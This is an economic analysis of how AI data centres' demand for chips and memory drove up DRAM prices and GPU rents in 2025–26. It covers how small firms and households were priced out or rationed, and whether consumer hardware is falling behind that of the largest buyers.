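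By one estimate, the world's data centres increased their computation by 550 per cent from 2010 to 2018 and their electricity use by only about 6 per cent. Bashir, Irwin and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Computing*, explain such figures by noting that energy use equals the demand for computation divided by the computation done per unit of energy. Demand grew 6.5-fold, so efficiency must have grown about 6.1-fold. Bashir and colleagues treat this estimate as the most optimistic of several that differ widely. They also stress that much of the gain came from moving work out of small, inefficient server rooms into hyperscale data centres, which can only happen once. Still, the period shows that a huge increase in computing need not bring a comparable increase in energy use. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that data centres' energy use would double if past trends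 continued. Later studies found that it rose 24 per cent from 2005 to 2010 and 4 per cent in the next four years.

Wiesner and colleagues think reasoning models break this pattern. Developers used to be limited by the supply of human writing to train on, so past a certain point more computation helped little. A reasoning model can also learn from feedback on its own attempts at a problem. When it answers a question, it can use more computation to explore more possibilities and check its work for longer, which keeps improving the answer. Wiesner and colleagues expect that even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times, AI companies would put the gains into deeper reasoning and wider use.

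However, a buyer can have no saturation point and still have an elasticity of only 1. Wiesner and colleagues themselves say that performance improves with *exponential* investment in compute, so each equal step forward costs several times as much as the last. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute is worth the same amount to the buyer. The value of *C* units of compute is then *a* × ln *C* for some constant *a*, and the buyer does best by adding compute until one more unit is worth exactly its price:

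*a* ÷ *C* = *p*, so *p* × *C* = *a*

The buyer spends the same amount on compute whatever its price, so the quantity bought rises without limit as the price falls. Spending rises only if each step forward is worth more than the one before. Some economists believe this is true of AI. Zhang and Zhang assume it elsewhere in their model, reasoning that an AI model becomes far more valuable when it crosses a threshold such as learning to write working programs.

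Customers' choices suggest that falling cost raises demand for computing in some uses but not in others. On a scale of model ability from 0 to 1, Demirer and colleagues found that the best model available in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but 90 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter came from models at or below about 0.6. Programmers used models averaging 0.51 and translators 0.32. A translator whose cheap model already does the job well has no reason to pay for deeper reasoning. The number of tasks people give to models can still grow, however. Bashir and colleagues observe that making training ten times more efficient saves nothing if developers train ten times as many models.

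### Budgets and investors

Customers' budgets also limit demand. A firm that always spends a fixed sum on AI has an elasticity of exactly 1, because it turns every price cut into more compute. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) reports that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, or very roughly $280 billion across the private sector. Another four years of 50 per cent growth would take the figure past $10,000 per employee in 2030. Firms would pay that only if AI earned or saved them at least as much, and a lower price per token does not guarantee that.

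Data-centre owners and their investors also pay for chips, and they can act before customers do. In Sharma's explanation of growth, cloud companies use energy to earn revenue and reinvest the revenue in more data centres, so greater efficiency makes them expand faster. Customers' elasticity plays no direct part. The model makes a company's current energy use proportional to all the revenue it has ever earned. Data from Google and Meta for 2016 to 2022 fit this well, though almost any two steadily rising quantities would. When the supply of energy and materials starts to run down, growth in the model slows, and the curve becomes S-shaped.

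Investment can also fall, and chip purchases would fall first. A company with 100,000 chips that wants 150,000 next year buys 50,000. If it wants 165,000 the year after, it buys only 15,000, leaving aside replacements for worn-out chips. Its use of compute grows by 10 per cent that year, but its purchases fall by 70 per cent. If investors lost confidence in AI, chip orders could therefore collapse even while computing operations kept getting cheaper and people kept using more of them. Falling cost alone does not guarantee that demand for chips will keep rising.

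### Demand and supply

Even a large increase in demand makes hardware scarce only if supply cannot keep up, which is the third premise. Zhang and Zhang include a version of this point in their model. The price an AI company charges contains a congestion premium,

κ ÷ (1 − *Q* ÷ *Q̄*)

where *Q* is the use of its computers, *Q̄* their capacity and κ a constant. At half of capacity the premium is 2κ, at 90 per cent it is 10κ and at 99 per cent it is 100κ. The same increase in demand is almost harmless when there is room to spare and very expensive when there isn't. The high price also holds back the rebound, since people who would have used more compute at the lower price can no longer get it at that price. Chip and memory factories face the same arithmetic, so what data centres' demand does to everyone else depends on how close the factories are to their limits and how quickly their owners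 can add capacity.

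## Scarcity: how data centres and consumers compete for the same factories

The "memory shortage" that newspapers reported in 2025 and 2026 covers several things that affect buyers differently. When a price is high, anyone who pays it still gets the goods. In a shortage, buyers want more at the going price than sellers have, so some go without even though they are willing to pay it. Sellers then have to ration, for instance by serving their biggest customers first. A shortage in this strict sense ends once sellers raise the price far enough, though some buyers then can't afford the goods.

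### Two buyers and one set of factories

Suppose memory factories can make 100 units a month. At a price of *p*, consumers want 80 − *p* units and data centres want 40 − *p*. The price settles where the two demands add up to capacity:

(80 − *p*) + (40 − *p*) = 100, so *p* = 10

Consumers get 70 units and data centres get 30. Then an AI boom raises data centres' demand to 100 − *p*, and the same calculation gives a price of 40. Consumers now get 40 units and data centres get 60. Consumers get 30 fewer units than before, although their demand for memory and the factories' output have not changed. Data centres get more because they are willing to pay more, not because suppliers favour them.

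If manufacturers then raise capacity to 160, the price falls back to 10 and consumers again buy 70 units, while data centres buy 90. Consumers are worse off only until capacity catches up with demand. Variations on the example show the effects of rationing, contracts and a collapse in demand.

| Situation | Capacity | Price to consumers | Consumers get | Data centres get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
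| Boom | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Boom, but sellers keep the price at 10 and serve data centres first | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Boom, and data centres have contracts at a price of 25 | 100 | 55 | 25 | 75 |
| Boom, after new factories open | 160 | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| Boom over, new factories still there | 160 | 0 | 80 | 40 |

If sellers keep the old price and serve data centres first, consumers get only 10 units, far fewer than when the price rises to 40. If suppliers have instead promised data centres as much as they want at 25, data centres take 75 units and consumers bid the price of the remaining 25 up to 55. In the last row, the boom ends after the new factories have opened, and buyers take only 120 of a possible 160 units even at a price of zero. Real manufacturers would cut production long before the price fell that far, but memory companies have been through milder gluts several times.

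### How data centres came to take most of the memory

Sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from about $4 billion in 2023 to an estimated $77 billion in 2026, according to The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM needed about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, to supply the same number of bits. A company that moves three wafers from DDR5 to HBM therefore gets only about as many bits as one DDR5 wafer would supply. Better AI processors provide more operations per processor wafer, but they don't increase the number of bits per memory wafer.

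A Samsung executive cited in Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) said HBM could make up nearly 30 per cent of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20 per cent in 2026. If those are shares of wafers and total production doesn't grow, ordinary DRAM would lose about one eighth of its wafers, falling from 80 in every hundred to about 70.

The usual explanation for the shift, that HBM earns more, was plausible when ordinary DRAM sold for 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. By late October 2026 ordinary DRAM cost about $2 per gigabit, and the market research firm Counterpoint expected the newest HBM to approach $4, as TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports. If HBM still needs three times the wafers per gigabit, a wafer of ordinary DRAM brings in about 50 per cent more than a wafer of HBM at those prices, even before the cost of stacking HBM. Manufacturers had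 already committed much of their HBM output. Micron, for example, had reportedly sold 75 per cent of its 2027 output. But as the price of ordinary memory rises, making it becomes more profitable, which limits how far HBM can displace it.

Data centres mostly use ordinary memory rather than HBM. Engadget puts AI data centres' share of the world's DRAM in 2026 at roughly 70 per cent, and HBM makes up 20 per cent of production, so about half of all DRAM must be going into servers as ordinary memory. Server modules contain much the same DDR5 chips as desktop memory, which means households and hyperscalers compete for nearly the same product. TrendForce, another market research firm, found that North American cloud companies signed multi-year supply contracts and then ordered extra server modules. These orders did the most to push up contract prices in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動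 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

Consumers felt the effects suddenly. In October 2025 OpenAI announced plans with Samsung and SK Hynix that could eventually require up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. The plans set a target for future capacity and took no memory out of the shops at the time, according to The National. In November, however, Samsung was charging up to 60 per cent more for some chips than in September. By December the price of memory modules for personal computers had roughly quadrupled in two months, according to Axios' *How the AI boom is making your phone, PC and game console* (2025). That month Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under Crucial, its brand for people who build or upgrade their own computers, though it continued to supply computer manufacturers.

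The terms on which memory is sold also changed in 2026. Memory makers and their customers used to rely on informal agreements for long-term supply. Citi analyst Peter Lee says in Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* that both sides now want binding contracts of up to five years, and that customers must pay 25 to 30 per cent in advance or help pay for new factories. SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029, and Micron has sold at least $150 billion of memory in advance.

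TrendForce estimates that nearly half of DRAM purchases fall under contracts that cap the price. In the two-buyer example, such contracts protect the buyers who have them and push the price increase onto everyone else. Two published prices suggest that this is happening. Manufacturers received an average of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, while the contract price of a standard DDR5 chip in September worked out at $3.00 per gigabit. Differences between types of memory may explain some of the gap, and capped contracts presumably explain some of the rest.

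### Prices and sales up to November 2026

Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped rose by only about 4 per cent. If both figures compare the same two quarters, the average price rose by a factor of

4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

The 4 per cent may instead be the growth since the previous quarter. But even if shipments grew by 16 per cent over the year, which is how much IDC expected supply to grow in 2026, that is very little extra memory for a fourfold rise in price. Either way, this is strong evidence for the third premise's claim that supply is slow to grow.

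The table below shows how the increase reached buyers. The contract price comes from TechRadar, the retail prices from The National and the prices of finished devices from Hindustan Times. Some are given as percentage increases, from which the earlier price can be calculated.

| Product | Earlier price | Later price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, contract price | $8.70 (October 2025) | $48 (September 2026) | 5.5 times |
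| Corsair 32-gigabyte memory kit, Amazon US | $52 (June 2025) | $250 (September 2026) | 4.8 times |
| Crucial 1-terabyte solid-state drive, Amazon US | $100 (2025) | $392 (2026) | 3.9 times |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | $1,999 (launch, January 2025) | $4,329 (Amazon US, July 2026) | 2.2 times |
| Amazon Echo Dot speaker | $50 (2025) | $80 (late 2026) | 1.6 times |
| Microsoft Xbox | $450 (2025) | $600 (late 2026) | 1.3 times |

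Prices rose less for products where memory makes up less of the cost. The graphics card is a slightly unfair comparison, because its launch price is the manufacturer's suggested price, and shops often charge more for a card in demand.

Consumers have lost more than the rise in device prices shows. According to IDC, memory made up 15 to 20 per cent of the cost of a mid-range phone's components in late 2025. At that share, a manufacturer paying four times as much for memory would spend 45 to 60 per cent more on components. Phone prices have not risen nearly that much, partly because companies with long contracts pay less and some accept lower profits. Samsung's phone division made its first operating loss. Other companies offer less for the money. Motorola's latest Edge phone costs $50 more than the last one and has half the storage, a smaller screen and a smaller battery.

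Official price indexes should capture some of this, because statisticians try to count a cut in quality at an unchanged price as a price increase. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reports that American prices for computers and peripherals rose at an annualised rate of 25 per cent in the three months to October 2026, which is about 5.7 per cent over the three months. In October, smartphone prices rose 1.7 per cent and television prices 3.3 per cent, according to Fight Back! News' *Inflation higher than predicted in October* (2026). The Labor Department could not publish a twelve-month change, because a government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices in October 2025, according to CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* (2026).

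Sales fell too. Manufacturers shipped 62.7 million personal computers in the third quarter of 2026, 20.1 per cent fewer than a year before, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Part of the drop occurred because manufacturers and shops had stocked up earlier in the year to avoid price increases. Shipments fell by only 3.8 per cent in the second quarter. Combining the two quarters, which removes some of this effect, gives a fall of about 12 per cent. IDC also blames a weakening economy.

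The National reports that IDC expects 11.3 per cent fewer PCs in 2026, at average prices 18.3 per cent higher. Buyers would then spend about 5 per cent more in total on fewer machines. IDC's pessimistic scenario in December 2025 was a fall of 8.9 per cent and a price increase of 6 to 8 per cent.

### Who went without

W5 Technologies, an Arizona company that makes communications equipment for the defence industry, ordered servers in the winter of 2025–26 to meet a deadline in May. In late May it learned that they were on their way, but days later the supplier said it had given them to a "more important order". Elaine Ferguson, a vice president at W5, told Hindustan Times that the manufacturer considered the firm unimportant because it was neither a major corporation nor a large data-centre operator. This is rationing by size, which the argument's fourth premise allows for. W5 eventually found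 servers from three smaller manufacturers. They cost an extra $2,000 and required some additional testing, so the harm to W5 was modest.

Other small buyers fared worse. Suppliers pulled out of their agreements with Framework, a San Francisco company that sells personal computers, after customers had ordered machines. Framework had to reduce the memory in those machines and cut its prices to match. A developer of driver-assistance systems paid 40 times what it had budgeted for one component. Purism, a small maker of computers and phones, searches eBay daily for memory and sometimes buys five or twelve units at a time.

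Large companies have also struggled to get memory. Carl Kawaja, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, said Elon Musk told him about offering Samsung a long-term commitment to buy memory for Tesla. Samsung's chairman replied that everyone was offering that. Musk then offered to guarantee the financing of new factories, and got the same answer. The story is second-hand and Samsung declined to comment, but it fits a market in which such offers no longer get a buyer priority.

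These are anecdotes from reporters looking for buyers in difficulty, and nobody publishes a count of refused orders. The best measurement of a shortage in the strict sense comes from The National, which tracked one Corsair memory kit on Amazon's American site. The kit was always in stock in the summer of 2025, but only between 11 and 21 per cent of the time in the four months from November. On 1 October 2026, 11 of the 14 storage products the newspaper tracked at a retailer in the Emirates were out of stock.

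In December 2025, IDC predicted that the largest PC makers would gain market share because they had bigger stocks and more leverage with suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, however, the three largest makers shipped 11.6 million fewer computers than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* (2026). IDC's figures imply that the whole market shrank by about 15.8 million, so the top three would account for nearly three quarters of the fall, more than their usual share of sales. They may have stocked up more than others in the spring. Still, selling tens of millions of computers a year did not protect them from the shortage.

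Data centres win mainly by paying more. Memory makers have raised prices for cloud companies too, and TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND flash, the memory that stores files, will take 47 per cent of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. TrendForce expects that spending to grow by half between the two years. On this forecast, the cloud companies would spend more than twice as much on memory in 2027 as in 2026, and slightly less on everything else, including processors, buildings and power. The high prices they pay to outbid consumers therefore also limit how much computing capacity they can add.

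When some large buyers cut their orders, consumers got little of the freed supply. TrendForce found that Chinese cloud companies reduced their server memory orders at the start of the fourth quarter of 2026, and that North American cloud companies took most of the memory they gave up (聯合新聞網, *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*, 2026).

### Renting AI chips

Small firms that need AI chips usually rent them, but rental chips also ran short in early 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 participants in the rental market every month. Its report *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) shows that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. These prices are midpoints of a range, and SemiAnalysis has some commercial interest in the market because it also helps customers find chips.

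Customers who wanted chips on demand, without a contract, could not get them. Cloud companies usually set a fixed on-demand price and rarely change it, so when demand rises the chips run out before the price rises. By March all types of GPU had sold out. Those who already had chips would not give them up, and when SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 older GPUs, half had none. Some tenants sublet part of the clusters they had rented.

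The largest AI developers mostly sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips at a time, often before the data centre is ready, while smaller AI firms normally rent for one to three years. In early 2026 the largest developers also renewed contracts on their old H100s and rented more chips on shorter terms, which left fewer for smaller firms. The memory shortage reduced the supply further. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies put off buying new machines that would have added chips to the rental market.

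Even then, renting an H100 cost no more than it had early in the AI boom. The price history on the page for SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. The industry was surprised that the rent on a four-year-old chip went up at all, because most observers had expected newer, more efficient chips to make it steadily cheaper.

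Estimates of how far rents rose depend on the measure used. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which combines contract surveys with prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, while the firm's one-year contract price rose by 38 per cent. Advertised prices tend to change late, so an index that relies partly on them can miss a shortage that renters already face.

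Data from Ornn, a company that tracks rental prices, differ more sharply. They show rents for the H100 and the newer B200 falling about 23 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and recovering from April and May. Two news reports of a blog post based on these data give different figures for the rise from January to October. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35 per cent for the H100 and 160 per cent for the H200, while a Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54 and 143 per cent. In the Asianet Newsable report, 143 per cent is the amount by which the best-performing chip's rent exceeded what it would have been if the chip had lost value evenly over six years, so the Russian figure may come from mixing up the two comparisons. Both report rents well above January's.

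In mid-October the average price in completed H100 rentals from neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures cover different rentals and dates, but a customer who saw only the advertisements would have expected much higher prices.

The rental market then seems to have turned within weeks. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia hardware. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, an investment newsletter that takes a gloomy view of the industry, writes that SemiAnalysis reported on 25 November that SpaceX had cut the rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by as much as 35 per cent. On 1 December S&P Global Energy began publishing daily rental prices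 for four Nvidia chips, because rents are so hard to compare across chips, providers and contracts. It is too early to tell whether rents have fallen for small customers as well as for buyers of large blocks, but a price cut of that size is hard to reconcile with a shortage.

### Other explanations for the memory shortage

Memory prices have always gone up and down. Manufacturers invest when prices are high, but factories take years to build, so the new capacity arrives all at once, prices collapse and investment stops until the next shortage. After a glut in 2022 and 2023 the memory makers cut both production and investment, which must have left them less able to meet the AI boom. The cycle explains why supply was so tight when demand rose, but not why data centres rather than phones or PCs drove the rise, or why prices went so high. In the previous boom, server memory peaked at about $1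 per gigabit in 2018, by Counterpoint's measure, roughly half the average price for all DRAM in late 2026. The consultancy Bain calls the present change "structural, not cyclical", according to The National, but people who say this during a boom have often been wrong.

As Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron moved production lines from DDR4 to DDR5 memory, supplies of DDR4 fell while many devices still needed it, and its price rose. In October 2026 an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $27.50, or $3.44 per gigabit, which is more than the $3.00 per gigabit that buyers paid for DDR5 in September. Smaller Taiwanese manufacturers such as Nanya have done very well by supplying older types. But the changeover should have made DDR5 more plentiful, and its contract price still rose 5.5 times in a year, so most of the increase in memory prices must have another cause.

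American tariffs may explain part of the rise in US prices for an Xbox or a laptop, but they cannot explain much of the rise in memory prices, which was about as large in countries without those tariffs. The price of one DDR5 kit on Amazon's American site rose from $125 to $550, or 4.4 times as much. In the Emirates, a comparable kit cost about 450 dirhams in April 2025 and over 2,000 in the autumn of 2026, or about 4.5 times as much. Contract prices for chips, which buyers pay before any import duty, rose even more.

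### The graphics-card shortage of 2020–22

The closest precedent for consumers is the shortage of graphics cards that began in late 2020. Nvidia launched a new generation of gaming cards that September, when people were spending the pandemic at home and buying computers. Rising cryptocurrency prices also made it profitable to run graphics cards day and night to mine Ethereum, which meant doing calculations to earn new coins. Factories could not meet the demand, and for more than a year resellers charged two or three times the official price for some cards. Some shops held lotteries for the chance to buy one. In 2021 Nvidia tried to separate gamers from miners by limiting how fast new gaming cards could mine Ethereum and selling different cards to miners.

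The shortage ended abruptly in 2022. Cryptocurrency prices fell, people who had bought computers during the pandemic did not need another, and miners sold their used cards. In September Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. By then shops were selling many cards below their official prices, and Nvidia had taken a charge of about $1.3 billion, mainly for stock it no longer expected to sell. Well-funded buyers had taken much of the supply for about two years, and the market recovered mostly because their demand collapsed, while new factories contributed little.

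The memory shortage could end in the same way if investors lost confidence in AI, since purchases of new hardware would fall before the use of existing hardware did. A quick recovery is less likely this time, because data centres serve many customers and have signed contracts for years ahead, while miners depended on the price of a few coins. Gamers could also use miners' old cards, but old AI chips are mostly unsuitable for a household PC and their HBM is fixed inside the package. Consumers would therefore have to wait for factories to switch wafers back to ordinary memory.

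### What would show the scarcity to be temporary or lasting

The memory makers expect a long shortage. Samsung's finance chief said in the summer of 2026 that it would probably get worse in 2027 and that supply would stay tight through 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026). SK Hynix's chairman expects production to fall 20 per cent short of demand until at least 2030. These executives know their order books better than outsiders do, but they are also negotiating five-year contracts with customers, who will pay more if they fear a long shortage.

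Outside forecasters are less certain. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of 2026 and by less in each quarter of 2027. Together, its quarterly forecasts for 2027 imply that prices will end that year 8 to 31 per cent higher than they began it. In its main scenario, prices then fall from the first quarter of 2028 as supply grows and server sales slow. In a scenario that is more pessimistic for memory makers, server makers and neoclouds cut back sooner and prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027.

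Chinese memory makers could bring relief earlier. Jason Chen, the head of the PC maker Acer, expects prices could level off in 2027 as cheaper Chinese memory arrives, Engadget reports. The effect may be modest at first. According to TrendForce's figures for the third quarter of 2026, companies outside the six it lists earned just under a tenth of DRAM revenue, and China's producers presumably account for most of that. If they increased their output by half, world supply would grow by about 5 per cent. That could still matter to consumers, because manufacturers could put all of the extra memory into phones and PCs.

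New factories could do more to ease the shortage. Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028, but Deloitte estimates that new factories may add little before 2029 or 2030. In the two-buyer example, 50 per cent more capacity would lower the price from 40 to 15 and give consumers 65 units, nearly as many as before the boom. But if data centres' demand also grew from 100 − *p* to 160 − *p*, the price would be 45 and consumers would get only 35 units, fewer than during the shortage.

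The supply of ordinary memory will depend as much on what the new factories make as on their size. Some in the industry expect HBM to reach almost 40 per cent of DRAM production by 2029. If these are shares of wafers, and capacity has grown by half by then, ordinary memory would have 90 wafers for every 80 it has now, an increase of only one eighth in three years. Improved designs will get more bits out of each wafer, but servers will need many of those bits too.

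Prices after the new capacity opens will be the clearest evidence of whether the shortage was part of the old price cycle. If ordinary DRAM falls well below $1 per gigabit, the 2018 peak, and continues towards the 20 to 30 cents of the past, the shortage will have been an unusually large swing in that cycle. If prices stay near $2 with 50% more capacity, data centres' demand will have grown about as fast as supply. Small firms could still face rationing after prices fall if manufacturers kept insisting on large deposits and long contracts, or diverted small customers' orders to bigger ones.

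Five-year contracts signed in 2026 run until 2031, well after TrendForce expects prices to start falling. When memory companies relied on informal agreements, customers could stop buying in a downturn, and the unwanted chips made memory cheaper for everyone else. A cloud company that has paid 30 per cent in advance has a strong reason to take delivery. If these contracts hold, less surplus memory will reach consumers in the next downturn than in earlier ones. But if the cloud companies renegotiate as soon as prices fall, consumers could get cheap memory again quite quickly.

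## Whether consumer hardware falls behind

The memory shortage has made home computers more expensive, but a household that pays more for a machine may still be able to do more with it than it could a few years ago. Absolute access is what a household or small firm can run on hardware it can afford. Relative access is how that compares with what the largest buyers can run, measured either as a ratio or as a lag in months.

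Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a graphics card's share of the total falls to about a thirty-sixth of its original size in three years. But a card bought in 2023 can still do everything it did when it was new, and it can do more if developers have since released better models that fit on it.

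Owners of expensive laptops can run much better AI models than they could in 2024, but they have fallen much further behind large buyers in computing power. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best MacBook Pro that Apple sold had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Over those two years, the best open-weight model that such a laptop could run went from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on several tests. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

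### How a slow lane could form

For decades, big and small buyers mostly used the same kind of processor, the general-purpose CPU. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) explain in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that sales of one generation of chips paid for a better one, which attracted new buyers and so funded further improvement. Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in a decade, and could spread the cost over a market with more than two billion PCs in use. Households therefore benefited from what banks and laboratories spent on computers, and vice versa.

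The cycle weakened when progress slowed. At the peak, a dollar bought 48 per cent more CPU performance each year, a 50-fold gain over ten years. From 2008 to 2013 the rate was 8 per cent, which would roughly double performance over the same period. Customers had less reason to upgrade, and Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five to six years instead of every four. The fixed costs of making leading-edge chips were rising 13 per cent a year while the chip market grew 5 per cent. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 to four in little more than a decade.

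Slower progress also changed the choice facing a large user. A specialised processor does a narrow range of calculations much faster, but somebody has to pay for its design, and in 2018 a leading-edge design cost about $80 million. If the specialised chip is twice as fast and CPUs improve by 48 per cent a year, CPUs catch up in under two years, so the user may as well wait. At 8 per cent a year they need nine. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a user would have to make before specialising paid off:

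| Advantage of the specialised chip | CPUs improve 48% a year | CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| Twice as fast | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

Deep learning suits specialised chips because its calculations are regular, can run in parallel and need little precision. Once its users switch to those chips, their money no longer pays for better CPUs, so CPUs improve even more slowly and more users leave. Thompson and Spanuth expected three groups to stay behind in a "slow lane": users whose calculations gain little from specialised hardware, such as databases; those with too little demand to justify a specialised chip, such as scientists with rare calculations; and small users who might have enough demand together but can't coordinate an order.

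Large buyers have behaved as Thompson and Spanuth expected. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly ten times the number needed to justify designing a chip with only a twofold advantage, though design costs have probably risen since 2018.

The prediction fits home users less well, because households can buy specialised processors too. Nvidia sells gaming cards from the same Blackwell generation as its data-centre chips. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests three of these cards for small firms that find an H100 far too expensive, running open-weight models of 8 to 27 billion parameters in 79 configurations. Thompson and Spanuth partly allow for this, describing GPUs as specialised chips that still serve a broad range of uses. They also worried that a slowly growing market could not pay for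 new factories, but spending on AI chips has since grown fivefold in two years. Gamers benefit wherever gaming cards and data-centre chips share a design, and the two have diverged mainly in memory and the connections between chips.

### Memory and connections

A computer running a language model has to hold the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, in memory. To write each token, the processor has to read the parameters the model uses for it. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, takes about 40 gigabytes in compressed form. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip can read 546 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 14 tokens per second with this model, and in practice it manages 8 to 12. AMD's MI455X, a data-centre chip described in PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*, can read 23,300 gigabytes per second, enough to read the same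 parameters about 580 times per second.

The gap in memory capacity has also widened. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022, the RTX 4090, has 24 gigabytes, while the H100 of the same year has 80, or 3.3 times as much. The RTX 5090 of 2025 has 32 gigabytes, while the MI455X has 432, or 13.5 times as much.

Even data-centre chips are short of memory relative to their speed. According to a study of AI hardware copied on Longterm Wiki, their memory capacity has doubled about every four years, while their computing performance has doubled every 2.3 years. Data centres get round this by joining many chips together. Nvidia's NVLink connection lets H100s exchange data seven times as fast as PCI Express 5.0, the standard connection inside a PC. Recent gaming cards have no NVLink, so anyone running a larger model on two of them has to use PCI Express.

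The gap matters most for agents, which have to keep a lot of text in memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and connections as well as speed. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the H200, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In a test with the model Kimi K3, however, the GB300 reached about half the speed the index implied.

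A home graphics card can't handle a context of 262,000 tokens without compromises. Epoch AI assumes that a cache for 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 1.07 gigabytes) in a typical model. At that rate, 262,000 tokens would need more than 200 gibibytes, about seven times the memory of an RTX 5090. Newer models use smaller caches, but a context this long still needs far more memory than a gaming card has.

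Consumer chips come much closer to data-centre chips in efficiency when both run the same model. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compares the M4 Max, a laptop chip, with Nvidia's B200 on Qwen3-32B, which fits on both, and finds that the B200 delivers only 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt. Consumer hardware lags mainly in how large a model it can hold, how much text it can keep in memory and how many people it can serve.

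### Three budgets

In the model by Pilz and colleagues, absolute access improves for everyone while the leaders stay ahead. They illustrate this with a large investor who wants to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company that builds AI into its products, and an actor with very little compute, such as an individual. They give no budgets, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the three spend $1 billion, $10 million and $10,000 on training a model, and that performance is

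*p* = log₁₀(dollars × efficiency)

Efficiency, which covers both hardware and algorithms, starts at 1 and grows tenfold each year. That is close to the actual pace. Epoch AI estimates that each year developers need about a sixth as much training compute to reach the same capability, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute. Together, these make a gain of about ninefold a year.

| Year | Large investor | Secondary actor | Individual | Large investor, if its budget doubles every year |
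|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 16.8 |

Suppose writing a working program takes a performance of 10. The large investor reaches it in year 1, the secondary actor in year 3 and the individual in year 6. The cost of that capability falls from $1 billion to $10,000, which is the access effect. The performance effect is the rise within each column. By the time the individual can train a model that writes working programs, the large investor's model has reached a performance of 15.

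With constant budgets, the lag in years is

log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(yearly growth in efficiency)

If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, a budget 100,000 times smaller means a lag of five years. If it grew 100-fold a year, the lag would be two and a half years. Faster progress therefore shortens the followers' lag even if hardware remains just as unequally distributed.

In the last column, the large investor doubles its budget each year, and AI developers have recently increased theirs even faster. The individual still reaches 10 in year 6, so absolute access is unchanged, but the gap in performance grows from 5 to 6.8, so relative access is worse.

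Pilz and colleagues think that in practice leaders pull ahead this way, and not just because of their budgets. OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023, so small developers can no longer simply copy the best methods. Companies that design their own chips probably also get them earlier and more cheaply than outsiders do.

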